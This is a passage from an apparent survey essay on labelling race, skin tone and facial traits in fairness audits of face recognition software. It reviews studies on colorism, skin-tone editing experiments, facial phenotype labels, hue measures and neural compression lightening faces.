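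The dimensions can also influence each other. Hanna and colleagues cite research in which Americans who had lost a job or gone to prison were more likely to describe themselves with a darker category in later surveys. Benthall and Haynes report that other sociologists attribute this finding to errors in the survey data, so it is less certain than the mismatches themselves. Hanna and colleagues also cite a comparison of five ways of recording race as predictors of inequality. The results differed for each, and a five-category version of self-identified race explained the most variation in income, housing and health.

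### Labels from photographs

Hanna and colleagues warn that when third parties label the people in an image dataset, the annotators have only appearance to go on, so researchers must take care that race "is not reduced to phenotype". Suppose an annotator looks at Ana's photograph and picks "Black". The dataset stores this first impression in a column headed "race", and the next researcher to use the dataset treats it as a fact about Ana, though nobody checked whether she belongs to that group. Recording race this way also encourages the idea that a careful observer can simply see it.

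They advise researchers who group people by visible traits to name the groups by those traits, keep them distinct from racial categories, and publish how they chose the categories and decided who belonged in each. Hanna and colleagues also want researchers to collect more than one measure of race where possible. Benthall and Haynes regard a racial label as the record of an event, so they ask for a note beside each label saying who assigned it, when, and under what circumstances.

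Before this advice, researchers often did not explain their categories. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, 2023) summarizes a study of 60 papers about race from the 2018 to 2020 meetings of a leading conference on fairness in computing. Abdu and her colleagues found 14 schemes for dividing people by race. The most common, in 11 papers, used only two groups, Black and white. About a fifth of the papers gave a reason for their choice, and some of the reasons were technical, such as the convenience of having two groups.

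Abdu and her colleagues also counted skin tone as one of the five broad types of racial scheme, because some researchers used it as one. In *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, Mickel (2024) later proposed CIRCSheets, a framework for documenting which racial categories developers chose, what they assumed, and how they assigned people to those categories.

Readers can misinterpret even clear labels, as happened in press coverage of *Gender Shades*. They can discover the mistake by going back to a well-documented study, but they cannot do so with a dataset that has an unexplained "race" column.

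### Facial measurements and physiognomy

Hanna and colleagues welcome the move from racial categories to visible traits in tests of vision software, and credit Buolamwini with starting it, but they say it is not "a full-stop solution". One reason is that people still treat the traits as race. The other is the history of physiognomy, the practice of reading character from the face, and phrenology, which did the same with the shape of the skull. Both helped support scientific racism and eugenics. Hanna and colleagues warn that researchers who sort faces by their proportions could revive physiognomy if someone uses the measurements to predict what people are like inside.

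Their example is a dataset that IBM released in 2019 and described in *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019). For the sake of fairness, IBM's team wanted to know whether the photographs used to build face recognition software covered the variety of human faces. The team concluded that age, gender and skin color were not enough to measure that variety. It started with 100 million photographs from Flickr and kept about a million faces that were large, sharp and facing forward.

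Software then marked 68 points on each face. From these, the team located 19 landmarks that anatomists use, such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. They used the landmarks to calculate distances, areas and ratios, including the width of the nose divided by its height. They also recorded symmetry, contrast around the eyes and lips, skin color as a typology angle, and estimates of age and gender, but did not label anyone's race.

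The dataset gives some support to the worry about physiognomy. The IBM team explained their interest in facial proportions partly by noting that skin color alone does not predict race well. This assumes that more measurements might predict race, which is the mistake Hanna and colleagues describe. The team also took their symmetry measure partly from research on what makes faces attractive, so the measure was already tied to judgments about faces before IBM collected any photographs.

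A person's nose ratio is no evidence of their character, but there is a good case for measuring faces. If software fails on certain face shapes, testers who never record face shape will not find out, and may blame skin tone for the errors. Refusing to publish the measurements would not prevent much misuse, since the IBM team used free software to locate the points on each face and anyone with photographs can do the same. The danger is mostly in what people predict from the measurements. A tester could reduce it by publishing error rates for different face shapes without the measurements of each face, although other researchers would then find the results harder to check.

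### What causes an error and who bears the harm

Hanna and colleagues concede in a footnote that a vision system can only process what is visible, so for such a system appearance-based observed race and phenotype are in a sense the same thing. Software that receives only a photograph must treat two identical photographs identically, whatever race the people in them reported on a census form. If its error rates differ by race, something in the photographs must account for the difference. To fix the software, an engineer needs to know whether the problem comes from skin tone, hair, face shape or something else in the picture.

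Visible traits explain errors better than race does, but lighting and pose can also differ between groups, as they did in the *Gender Shades* portraits. These differences sometimes have social causes, such as which institutions can afford a good photographer.

The traits also do not explain why the software handles them poorly. Merler and colleagues looked at eight well-known collections of face photographs and found that in six of them more than 80% of the faces had lighter skin, though the collections did not all define "lighter" in the same way. If a program fails on dark skin, the reason is its developers' choice of photographs. Hanna and colleagues draw a similar lesson from public health, where many researchers now study the effects of racism instead of the effects of race.

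Software with equal error rates can still harm one race more than another. Suppose that face identification software points to an innocent person in 1% of police searches, whatever the race or skin tone of the person in the photograph. In an invented city with 100,000 Black and 100,000 white residents, the police run 5,000 searches on photographs of Black people and 1,000 on photographs of white people. If the innocent person is always of the same race as the person in the photograph, the software points the police to 50 innocent Black residents and 10 innocent white ones. Testing the software's error rates by skin tone or by race would show no gap. The fivefold difference comes from the number of searches the police run on each group, and it appears only when someone counts the outcomes by race.

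Observed race would probably be the best label for that count, since officers act on what they see. Self-declared race would suit a study of whether community members trust the police afterward. Skin tone alone would put a dark-skinned Indian engineer and a dark-skinned Black teenager in one group, although the police may treat them very differently.

Harm can sometimes be seen without calculating error rates or labelling people by race or skin tone. Hanna and colleagues cite a survey of 13 places in the United States that used software to predict crime. In nine of them, the predictions were suspect because the software had taken in data that the police produced while under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices.

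A tester who wants to repair a vision system should therefore begin with visible traits. Finding out whom the system hurts usually requires some form of race label and records of how people use the system. Many audits try to use a single set of groups for both purposes. When those groups are skin tones, the audit can provide useful evidence about causes, but any conclusions about racial harm are guesses.

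### Groups learned from data

A tester who accepts that race labels are necessary faces a dilemma that worried Benthall and Haynes. Software that ignores race will reproduce the racial inequality already present in its data, but using racial categories, even to make the software fairer, reinforces categories originally created to rank people. They wanted to avoid both problems by having a program find the groups that society actually keeps apart.

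Their method starts with yes-or-no facts about each person related to appearance, social class and national origin. The facts about appearance might come from photographs. A program adds up the facts for everyone in each neighborhood and uses a standard technique, principal component analysis, to find the combination of facts on which neighborhoods differ most. It then scores each person on that combination and divides people into groups at a cutoff. A second version uses pairs of people who know each other instead of neighborhoods. Developers would use the resulting groups in place of race when adjusting software to be fair.

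In an invented city with two neighborhoods, 80% of people in the north have darker skin, 80% rent their homes and 30% were born abroad. In the south, the figures are 20%, 20% and 30%. The neighborhoods differ equally in skin tone and renting but not in birthplace, so the program gives equal weight to the first two and none to the third. If the cutoff requires both darker skin and renting, the program puts darker-skinned renters in one group and everyone else in the other.

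This grouping reflects a real way that the city separates people. It needs no official list of races, so it could work in countries where American categories make little sense, and it would change as the city changed. But it puts a Black woman who owns her home in the same group as white homeowners, even though a police officer who stops her car would not know that she owns a home.

Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested the system. The main risk, which they acknowledge, is that the program's groups may not resemble any recognizable race, in which case using them would do little about racial inequality. They add that a mismatch could instead reveal a form of discrimination that nobody had recognized. To find out which had happened, a researcher would need to collect racial labels at least once and compare them with the program's groups, although the method was meant to avoid those categories.

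Hanna and colleagues agree about the problem but not the proposed solution. They argue that people already sort one another by race, and that replacing race with something similar avoids the problem instead of measuring it. Groups based on where people live may also be of little use for studying courts, schools or employers, where race works in other ways. Hanna and colleagues expect people to interpret the new groups as races, just as customers of genetic ancestry testing companies interpret their results as race despite researchers' warnings.

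The objection about how people read new groups is the most persuasive of these, and it applies equally to skin tone. But it only counts against using the new groups alone. A researcher could use them alongside race labels to see where segregation follows race and where it follows something else. The objection about context supports making a separate version of the method for each institution, which Benthall and Haynes would probably not mind.

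### Colorism

So far skin tone has appeared mainly as a possible cause of errors, and race as a guide to who suffers from them. Colorism complicates this division. *The Unceasing Significance of Colorism* (Monk, 2021) defines it as discrimination in favor of lighter skin, straighter hair and more European features. It occurs within racial groups as well as between them. Monk, who later designed the Monk Skin Tone Scale, traces colorism in the United States to slavery, when slaveholders favored lighter-skinned people, many of them the children of white men who had raped enslaved women. Lighter-skinned people more often worked in the house and learned to read or practice a trade, and their families had a head start after emancipation.

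The one-drop rule hid this inequality in statistics, because surveys that record only "Black" group together people with very different experiences. According to Monk, white Americans aged 25 to 44 had on average 10.2 months more education than Black Americans of the same age, while the gap between the lightest- and darkest-skinned Black Americans was 15.4 months. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of skin tone, because the first gap is between the averages of two whole groups and the second is between the two ends of a scale. The figures also come from different surveys. Still, a gap of more than a year within one racial category is large.

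Monk also cites a study in which Black workers with medium skin earned 26.5% less than white workers, and those with dark skin earned 34.5% less. The gap for Black workers with light skin was small and not statistically significant. Darker-skinned Black Americans are also more likely than lighter-skinned ones to be stopped or arrested by police, and they serve longer sentences. Some researchers found the pattern even when they compared siblings. Siblings usually share a racial label and a family background, so these comparisons are better evidence than most that skin tone itself affects how people are treated.

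Similar patterns appear outside the United States. Castillo and Salgado (2026), in *Beyond pigmentocracy*, used surveys of about 23,000 people in 18 Latin American countries, in which interviewers rated each person's skin on the eleven-step PERLA scale. Among people with the same self-identified race, mother's education and other characteristics, each standard deviation of darker skin (a typical difference within a country) was associated with about 0.3 to 0.5 fewer years of schooling. The gap was largest in mostly white countries and smallest in those with large populations of mixed African descent.

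Castillo and Salgado call this a causal effect, which holds only if their controls captured everything else that matters. The ratings are also weak evidence because interviewers gave them after the conversation, so a person's speech or apparent wealth may have influenced how dark they seemed. When Castillo and Salgado adjusted for the habits of individual interviewers, the estimated penalty grew, which suggests that inconsistent ratings had made it look smaller.

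People can also face colorism from members of their own group. *Examining colorism, body image, and self-esteem*, a study of Black and South Asian teenagers in Britain, notes that in earlier research from Britain and the United States, colorism from one's own group was often more strongly linked to poor wellbeing than colorism from white people.

Skin tone is worth recording even when a tester is concerned only with harm. US anti-discrimination law lists color separately from race, so a dark-skinned Black worker can bring a color discrimination claim if her employer favors light-skinned Black workers. If that employer also screens applicants with software that fails more often on dark skin, dark-skinned Black applicants are disadvantaged by both the employer and the software. A single error rate for all Black applicants would hide the software's higher failure rate on them.

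A method from survey research could help with this. Kelly (2026), in *Reimagining "racial" stratification and inequality*, studied people in Trinidad and Tobago who identified as Black, East Indian or mixed, using four surveys with 8,878 respondents in all. She split each person's skin rating into their racial group's average and their difference from that average. Darker skin was associated with less schooling and fewer household goods, both overall and within every group. The within-group differences were largest among East Indians for schooling and among mixed-race people for household goods.

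A tester with both a race label and a skin tone rating for each face could likewise split each rating into the group's average and the face's difference from that average. If errors rise as faces get darker than their group's average, the racial label cannot explain the rise, and something that varies with skin tone within the group is involved. If errors vary only with the group averages, skin tone may be standing in for another difference between the groups, such as face shape or photograph quality. The method needs enough faces at both ends of each group's skin tone range, which few image datasets have.

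## Studies that separate skin tone from other facial features

Researchers have mostly used two designs to find out whether skin tone itself causes errors. In one, they change the skin tone in a photograph, leave the rest of the face alone, and run the software again. In the other, they compare people who share a racial label but differ in skin tone, as Kelly did in a study of schooling in Trinidad and Tobago. Most of these experiments date from 2018 to 2023 and tested software that is now several generations old, so their error rates are out of date, though their findings about causes are probably less so.

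### Lightening and darkening the same face

*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2018) was written mostly by researchers at IBM, one of the companies audited in *Gender Shades*. The team collected 1,204 portraits from the same six parliaments as that audit and sorted them by eye into dark-skinned and light-skinned people. IBM's classifier, as of August 2018, labeled 82.5% of the dark-skinned women correctly and at least 98.5% of every other group. It also gave each portrait a score from 0 (female) to 1 (male), so the team could measure small changes in the score even when the label stayed the same.

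An image file can store each pixel as one number for brightness and two for color. In these portraits, the color numbers were about the same for light and dark skin, and nearly all the difference was in brightness. The team could therefore change a person's apparent skin tone by changing brightness alone. The faster of their two methods found the most common brightness among a face's skin pixels and shifted the image's brightness to move that value to a new one, but the pictures often looked odd. The slower method, optimal transport, matched the full distribution of skin brightness to that of another face while changing the pixels as little as possible. It took up to a minute per picture, so the team used only ten target faces.

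Lightening the dark-skinned women's skin changed the score by 0.1 or less for 86.6% of them with the quick method and 76.6% with the slow one. Darkening the light-skinned women's skin changed it even less. Depending on the method, 5 or 9 of the 212 dark-skinned women got the right label only after lightening. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that skin type by itself had a minimal effect.

That is a fair description of all 212 women, but less so of those the software mislabeled. There were between 33 and 37 of them (the paper's figures differ slightly), so the nine corrections after lightening are about a quarter of the errors. The paper does not report how many correct labels became wrong after lightening, and any that did would reduce the net effect. Skin tone probably explained a small part of the gap.

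Muthukumar (2019), in *Color-Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, repeated the test on DEX, an open-source classifier from ETH Zurich, with similar results. Lightening corrected 8 or 10 of the roughly 39 errors on dark-skinned women. The face detector had already missed 16.5% of the dark-skinned women and 8.4% of the light-skinned women, who are excluded from the classification results.

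Muthukumar acknowledges that the edited pictures are not always realistic and that the method ignores lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru suspected that cameras expose dark skin badly and lose detail, which brightening a finished photograph cannot restore. The experiments are therefore evidence that the software did not react much to brightness itself, but they provide little evidence about bad exposure. The companies' software later improved on the same portraits, which counts against bad exposure as an explanation too.

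### Hair, lips and makeup

If skin tone had little effect, something else about these women must have caused the software's errors. Muthukumar and colleagues found that 29 of the 33 mislabeled dark-skinned women had short hair. They labeled every woman's hair as short or long and compared the accuracy of IBM's classifier on the two groups.

| Women | Dark skin | Light skin |
|---|---|---|
| short hair | 75% | 90% |
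| long hair | 92% | 99.5% |

About 72% of the dark-skinned women had short hair, compared with 46% of the light-skinned women. The percentages cannot all be right, because 90% accuracy on short-haired light-skinned women would mean about 14 errors, while 98.5% accuracy on all light-skinned women allows only 4 or 5. The direction of the differences is still plausible. Hair length seems to explain part of the accuracy gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women, since accuracy was lower for short-haired women at either skin tone and for dark-skinned women at either hair length.

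The team then cropped all the hair out of the portraits and trained new classifiers on the cropped faces. The gap remained. One of these classifiers correctly classified 66.3% of the dark-skinned women and 80.6% of the light-skinned women. Muthukumar and colleagues took this to mean that hair length did not cause the gap either. But the result shows only that other features can produce a gap when a classifier never sees hair. It is not evidence of how much IBM's product, which did see hair, relied on it.

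For the remaining features, the study used a method that looks for the smallest part of a face that would get the same label on its own. The method picked out the lips, eyes and cheeks for women and the nose and forehead for men. The classifier was trained on celebrity photographs, so it may have learned to use lipstick as a cue. The study suggests that differences in lip and cheek shape between women of African and European descent explain the errors, but it did not test this directly, and its evidence is an older study of face measurements.

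Guha Balakrishnan and colleagues extended the editing approach to several attributes of a face. They found that hair length, age and facial hair biased gender classification but skin color did not, according to *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy Explained by Hairstyles, Makeup, and Facial Morphology* (2021).

Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) did find an effect of skin color in *Beyond Skin Tone*. They used an image generator to lighten or darken the skin in 30,000 celebrity portraits, then tested how software from Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai and a public model, FairFace, classified gender. All four labeled more men as women when the skin was lighter. Amazon's accuracy on men fell from 94.8% to 90.7% with lighter skin and rose to 97.7% with darker skin, while its accuracy on women stayed between 98.8% and 99.8%. Similarly, when Muthukumar edited images of dark-skinned women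 to lighten their skin, DEX became slightly more likely on average to label them female.

Brightness shifts leave facial features unchanged but can look unnatural. A generator makes natural-looking pictures, but it was trained on photographs of celebrities, so it may also change other traits that accompany pale skin in those photographs. Thong and colleagues acknowledge that their generator sometimes altered the background or the direction of the gaze, and Muthukumar had avoided generators for a similar reason. Results from both kinds of edit suggest that darker skin makes classifiers slightly more likely to label a person male. The effect is too small to explain the 16-point gap between light-skinned and dark-skinned women in IBM's 2018 software.

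### False matches among African American men

Face recognition software compares two photographs, so skin tone could cause errors in more ways than in gender classification. In *Issues Related to Face Recognition Accuracy Varying Based on Race* (2020), Krishnapriya, Albiero and colleagues tested two publicly available programs, ArcFace and VGGFace2, on MORPH, a large collection of mugshots. With the same match threshold for both groups, African American subjects had more false matches and white subjects had more false non-matches.

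*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a chapter from the same collaboration, describes a test for an effect of skin tone. The team kept race and sex constant by using only African American men, and drew two samples of photograph pairs, each pair showing two different men. Pairs in the first sample scored just above the threshold at which 1 in 10,000 such pairs is a false match. Pairs in the second came from the middle of the score range, where no sensible threshold would produce a match. Three people rated the skin tone in each photograph from I (lightest) to VI (darkest), and at least two of them agreed on 93% to 96% of the images.

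The men in the first sample were no darker than those in the second for either program, although they should have been if darker skin caused false matches. Type V was the most common rating in both samples, followed by IV, VI and III.

The team repeated the experiment after correcting the colors of each picture against the standard gray background of MORPH mugshots. Six people rated skin tone in the corrected images, and software rated it by typology angle. The two samples again had similar skin tones.

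This is good, though not conclusive, evidence against the claim that false matches increase as skin gets darker. Hardly any of the men had light skin (rated I or II), so the experiment compared medium skin with dark skin. The ratings also came from photographs, which are an unreliable guide to skin tone even when annotators agree, and unreliable ratings tend to hide real effects.

*Revisiting the Fitzpatrick Scale and Face Photo-based Estimates of Skin Phenotypes* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020) simulated a recognition system whose scores depended on age, gender and skin lightness but not on race, generated 1,000 datasets, and fitted statistical models to each. When the models used lightness estimates from uncontrolled photographs, every one of them showed an effect of race that did not exist, because race was correlated with the differences in lightness that the estimates missed.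 Only about a quarter detected the real effect of lightness. Krishnapriya's experiments could not produce a false effect of race, because all the men had the same racial label, but they could have missed a modest effect of skin tone.

Skin tone does seem to matter in another way. Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer (2021), in *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications*, note that pairs of men with the same skin tone turned up more often among the near-false matches. Two people with the same skin tone, whether dark or light, are easier to confuse because they look more alike, so a group whose members have similar skin tones would have somewhat more false matches than a varied group.

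The team's earlier paper, *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (2019), reports that average image quality differed between the African American and white photographs but did not account for the difference in scores. The remaining possible causes are face shape, hairstyle and the photographs used to train the software. The high false match rates that NIST found for East Asian faces in 2019 also suggest that dark skin is not the main cause.

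### Weaker matches for dark skin on some cameras

In a US Department of Homeland Security experiment, *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) used data from a 2018 event at which 11 commercial systems photographed volunteers. They ran all the images through a single matching program, according to slides by Sirotin (2021), one of the researchers, so differences between the systems came from how they took the pictures. The researchers estimated how light each volunteer's skin was from a separate photograph, so a badly exposed test image could not affect the estimate.

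Two photographs of the same person scored higher when that person had lighter skin. Skin lightness predicted the score better than race did. The size of the effect depended on the system that took the photographs, and on some systems skin tone made little difference.

These results are compatible with those of Krishnapriya and colleagues, who studied false matches. Cook and colleagues compared photographs of the same person, so their result concerns false non-matches.

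Skin tone can contribute to a false non-match when the camera takes the picture. If a camera exposes dark skin badly, the photograph contains less detail and resembles the person's other photographs less. A better camera would fix this without any change to the matching program. The trade press article *Research indicates improved skin tone calibration can raise face biometrics accuracy* (Biometric Update, 2022) describes later work by Sirotin, which suggests that how manufacturers calibrate cameras for skin tone contributes to these gaps.

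The software is the most likely cause of a false match. If it was trained on few faces from a group, it may not have learned which features distinguish that group's members. It would then make false matches about as often among lighter-skinned members as among darker-skinned ones, as Krishnapriya and colleagues found among African American men. More varied training photographs might help a lot, while a better camera probably would not.

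Photo quality may also determine which group has more false non-matches. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* notes that in NIST's tests, white people had more false non-matches in mugshots, while African Americans had more in lower-quality images. Good lighting seems to remove the disadvantage that dark skin has for this error.

The effects of cameras and software are not fully separate. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (Wu, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) found more false matches between photographs of different people when both faces were too dark or both were too bright. Poor exposure can therefore raise false matches as well as missed matches. *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors* (Cook, Cuffney and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the Homeland Security group, traced other gaps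 to the programs that find a face in the picture before any comparison begins.

### Six traits instead of one

If skin tone explains only some errors, testers need to record other features. *Measuring Hidden Bias within Face Recognition via Racial Phenotypes* (Yucer, Tektas and colleagues, 2021) proposed replacing race labels with six traits related to race: skin type, eyelid type, nose shape, lip shape, hair type and hair color. Together the traits have 21 categories. Eyelids are labeled either "monolid", meaning the upper eyelid has no crease, which is common in East Asia, or "other".

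One annotator with experience in physical differences between races labeled 11,654 people from two collections of web photographs, Racial Faces in the Wild and the test portion of VGGFace2. The annotator looked at several photographs of each person and chose a category for every trait. Labeling each person took 10 to 20 seconds, and the whole job took 12 days. Using several photographs reduced the effect of odd lighting or makeup, but because there was only one annotator, nobody can measure how often another person would have chosen differently.

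Their main test was face verification. For each category, they drew 20,000 random pairs of photographs of the same person and 20,000 of different people, all from that category. They kept the 3,000 least similar pairs from the first set and the 3,000 most similar from the second, so the accuracy figures are for hard cases. They tested one program trained on an unbalanced collection of faces and another on equal numbers of people labeled African, Asian, Indian and Caucasian.

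| Trait | Accuracy after unbalanced training | Accuracy after balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Eyelid | monolid 88.3%, other 89.9% | monolid 89.7%, other 93.8% |
| Nose | wide 90.7%, narrow 92.9% | wide 91.0%, narrow 94.8% |
| Lips | full 90.0%, small 91.9% | full 93.2%, small 95.0% |
| Hair type | straight 91.3%, curly 92.0%, wavy 94.3%, bald 94.8% | curly 93.6%, straight 94.3%, wavy 95.5%, bald 95.7% |
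| Hair color | black 89.9%, brown 94.3%, gray 94.9%, red 96.3%, blonde 97.0% | black 91.4%, brown 94.8%, gray 95.8%, blonde 96.6%, red 96.8% |
| Skin type (I to VI) | 91.3%, 96.2%, 91.7%, 89.9%, 92.2%, 93.8% | 89.5%, 95.8%, 93.8%, 93.6%, 94.4%, 94.8% |

Accuracy was higher for type VI skin than for types III and IV under both kinds of training, so it did not fall steadily as skin got darker. With balanced training, accuracy was lowest for the lightest type, though that figure comes from only 602 pairs. Monolid eyes, wide noses, full lips and black hair were each associated with lower accuracy. Comparing only light with dark skin would not have shown most of these differences.

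Yucer and colleagues compared 10,000 random pairs of people for each combination of two different categories and found the highest false match rates in combinations that involved skin types V and VI or monolid eyes. Krishnapriya's result suggests caution in attributing the false matches to dark skin, since most people with types V and VI in these datasets were also labeled African.

Balanced training reduced the standard deviation across categories only slightly, from 2.4 points to 2.1. This is a weak test of balanced training, because the two programs also differed in design and in the number of people in their training data.

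For the second test they dropped hair color, merged the six skin types into three and sorted people by all the remaining traits at once. This left 43 combinations with enough photographs to test, and accuracy ranged from 78.9% to 96.5%. Some of these groups differ in only one trait. Among people with type III or IV skin, small lips, a narrow nose and straight hair, accuracy was 96.5% for those without monolid eyes and 91.7% for those with them. Both groups were large, each making up more than 7% of the collection. In all eleven pairs in their results that differ only in whether people have monolid eyes, accuracy was lower for those who do, by 3 to 15 percentage points.

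The effects of the other traits were less consistent. Yucer and colleagues write that wide noses and full lips always lowered accuracy when the other traits stayed the same, but their own figures include exceptions. For example, among dark-skinned people with small lips and curly hair, accuracy was higher for those with wide noses (92.2%) than for those with narrow ones (89.5%). The effect of skin tone was also mixed. With the other traits equal, groups with type V or VI skin did worse than groups with type III or IV skin in five comparisons and better in two. The average accuracy of the dark-skinned groups was 87.0%, against 92.6% for the lightest, but this difference includes the effects of the other traits.

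Some of the smallest groups made up only about 0.3% of the collection, a few dozen people, so chance may have strongly affected their results. The small group sizes also weaken the argument that traits reveal more bias than race labels do. Yucer and colleagues measured bias by how much accuracy varied between groups, and it varied more between groups defined by traits than between four races or two skin tones. Dividing the same people into more, smaller groups would increase this variation even if the software treated everyone alike.

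In a separate test, the software had to pick a person out of a database. Accuracy differed much less between categories, ranging from 92.9% for type I skin to 97.5% for bald people. Everyone in that test was in the database, which made the task easier than a police search, where the person may not be in the database.

### Whether the traits rebuild race

Yucer and colleagues hoped that traits would let testers study racial bias without sensitive or badly defined racial labels. This only partly works, because they chose traits that are associated with race, and the annotator's qualification was knowledge of racial differences. The categories are also coarse and lean toward a European standard, with two kinds of nose, two kinds of lips, and eyelids that are either monolid or "other". The largest dark-skinned combination, about 13% of the collection, has full lips, a wide nose and curly hair,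 which readers will probably take as a description of Black people rather than a set of measurements.

A combination of traits like this is close to a racial type. Like a stereotype, it leaves out people who identify as Black but have narrow noses or straight hair. It also protects privacy poorly, because someone who knows all six traits can often guess a person's racial label.

Comparing one trait at a time, though, gives engineers a specific feature to investigate, which race and skin tone cannot do. For example, a comparison of eyelids among otherwise similar faces tells an engineer where to look more precisely than the label "Asian" would. This doesn't prove that the eyelid causes the errors, because people with monolid eyes may share other features that nobody recorded, such as cheekbone shape. Testers can get most of the benefit by reporting each trait separately, without presenting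 combinations of traits as kinds of people.

### Describing skin by hue as well as lightness

Other researchers kept skin as the basis for groups but described it more fully. Thong and colleagues point out that two people can have equally light skin while one looks redder and the other yellower. They measured lightness (L*) and added the hue angle:

h* = arctan(b* / a*)

Here a* is how red the skin is and b* is how yellow. An angle of 0° is pure red and 90° is pure yellow. Skin with an a* of 15 and a b* of 15 has an angle of 45°, while an a* of 10 and a b* of 20 gives about 63°. Thong and colleagues call skin yellow above 55° and light above an L* of 60, and the two thresholds together give four groups. They used L* for lightness instead of the typology angle because that angle also depends on b*, so the two measures would overlap.

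They measured two popular collections of face photographs, CelebAMask-HQ, which has 30,000 images, and FFHQ, which has 70,000.

| Apparent skin color | CelebAMask-HQ | FFHQ |
|---|---|---|
| light and red | 47.0% | 52.8% |
| light and yellow | 27.5% | 13.4% |
| dark and red | 19.3% | 29.1% |
| dark and yellow | 6.3% | 4.7% |

Measuring lightness alone would show only that both collections have too few dark-skinned people. Measuring hue as well shows that darker, yellower skin is especially rare. Two image generators trained on FFHQ produced nearly the same proportions.

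Thong and colleagues also examined the program that Twitter had used to crop pictures. They put two faces in one image, recorded which face the program kept, and scored the faces with a rating system like the one used for chess players. They estimated from the ratings, across 22,500 such comparisons, that the program would keep a light-skinned face over a dark-skinned one about 61% of the time and a face with a red skin hue over one with a yellow hue about 58% of the time.

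The evidence on face verification is much weaker. On a test of 1,000 pairs, three programs were more accurate on light skin than dark and on red skin than yellow, but mostly by about one percentage point or less. Differences that small could easily be chance. One of the three, ArcFace, was most accurate on dark, yellow skin.

Thong and colleagues report that ethnic groups with similar skin tones can differ in hue, so hue can separate some groups that lightness puts together. But hue in a photograph also depends on the light. A warm lamp makes anyone's skin look yellower, so a tester who groups people by hue could be grouping them partly by lighting. Even a better measure of skin would not detect an error that depends on eyelids.

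### Letting the data choose the cut points

Any scale of skin tone needs boundaries between groups, and most testers take them from an older scale. Shilova, Malherbe and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables*, instead let a program place the boundaries where the software's treatment of people changes most. Their method, FairGroups, tries possible cut points along the scale and keeps the set with the highest value of

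sum over groups of (share of people in the group) × (group's rate − overall rate)²

The rate is how often people in the group get a favorable result. The square makes large differences count more, and the share keeps the method from picking out a handful of unusual people.

An invented example shows the effect of the share. Suppose the method may make only one cut. Splitting people into halves gives rates of 40% for the darker half and 60% for the lighter half, and scores 0.010. Separating the darkest 5% gives 20% for them and 52% for everyone else, and scores about 0.005. The first cut scores higher, so the method uses it, although the darkest 5% are treated much worse than the darker half as a whole. Allowing more groups reduces this problem, but a tester worried about a small minority should still check it separately.

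Shilova and colleagues tried the method on 84,602 pictures of women from the celebrity collection CelebA. They trained software to predict whether annotators had called a woman attractive, a label they acknowledge is biased and used only as an illustration. On average, the software rated women with darker skin as less attractive. With six groups, the usual typology angle bands scored 0.078 and FairGroups scored 0.092. When they applied the same cut points to a second collection, the scores were 0.079 and 0.090. The second test matters because a method that searches for the biggest differences in one dataset will always find some there.

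They also compared FairGroups with Thong's four groups of lightness and hue. Thong's standard boundaries showed one disadvantaged group, while FairGroups showed two. The second group's rate was about 20 points below average, but it had looked close to average under Thong's boundaries.

Shilova and colleagues also corrected the software by adjusting its scores separately for each group. This reduced the link between score and skin tone, measured on a scale where 0 means no link, from 0.126 to 0.039 with FairGroups' boundaries, but only to 0.095 with the usual bands. In both cases accuracy dropped by about one percentage point, from 79.3%.

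These groups have no meaning outside the task. A different program would produce different boundaries, so researchers couldn't compare "group 2" in one audit with "group 2" in another. Like the groups that Benthall and Haynes proposed to learn from neighborhoods, they can show where people fare differently but not why. These groups are also still defined only by skin tone, so a gap caused by hair or face shape will look like a gap caused by skin.

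### When software changes the skin tone

Unlike all of these tests, which treat skin tone as a trait of the person pictured, a 2025 study of image compression treats it as something the software can change. Neural compression uses one trained network to shrink an image into a very small file and another to rebuild it. The rebuilding network fills in missing detail based on its training, so it may replace unusual features with common ones.

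In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) tested nine neural compression models on Racial Faces in the Wild, which sorts people into African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian groups. These labels are a form of observed race, since the dataset's creators assigned them with software. The researchers treated Yucer's trait labels as correct for the original faces, trained a classifier to recognize skin type and the other traits, and checked how often it still gave an acceptable answer after compression.

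At low file sizes, the classifier's accuracy on skin type fell sharply for faces labeled African, which had become lighter, and stayed fairly stable for the other three groups. Faces labeled Asian lost their eyelid shape more often than other faces. Standard image quality measures, which compare the rebuilt picture with the original pixel by pixel or by general similarity, were almost the same for all four groups.

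The classifier caused part of this result. When the researchers blurred uncompressed pictures, the classifier gave more than 30% of the African faces a lighter skin type than before, compared with at most 6% in other groups. The researchers therefore asked people to label the skin type of original and compressed faces. At the smallest size, about ten bytes per face, people's accuracy at recognizing the original skin type of African faces dropped by 32%. This drop was smaller than the classifier's, but it confirms that compression did lighten the faces.

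The way the team scored skin type may still exaggerate the contrast. They counted an answer as correct if it matched any skin type that made up at least 5% of the racial group. Among the African faces, 58% were type V and 39% type VI, so any shift to type IV counted as an error. In a group spread over more types, skin could change by as much without counting as an error.

Training on one racially balanced collection reduced the gap at medium file sizes, but training on another did not reduce it and sometimes made it worse. Even a model trained only on African faces lightened some of them. A model trained only on African faces with type VI skin did much better, which suggests that the range of skin tones within a racial group matters as well as the number of people in it. Diffusion models, which rebuild a picture by gradually removing noise, changed African skin the most and Asian eyelids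 the least, while a generative adversarial network did the reverse.

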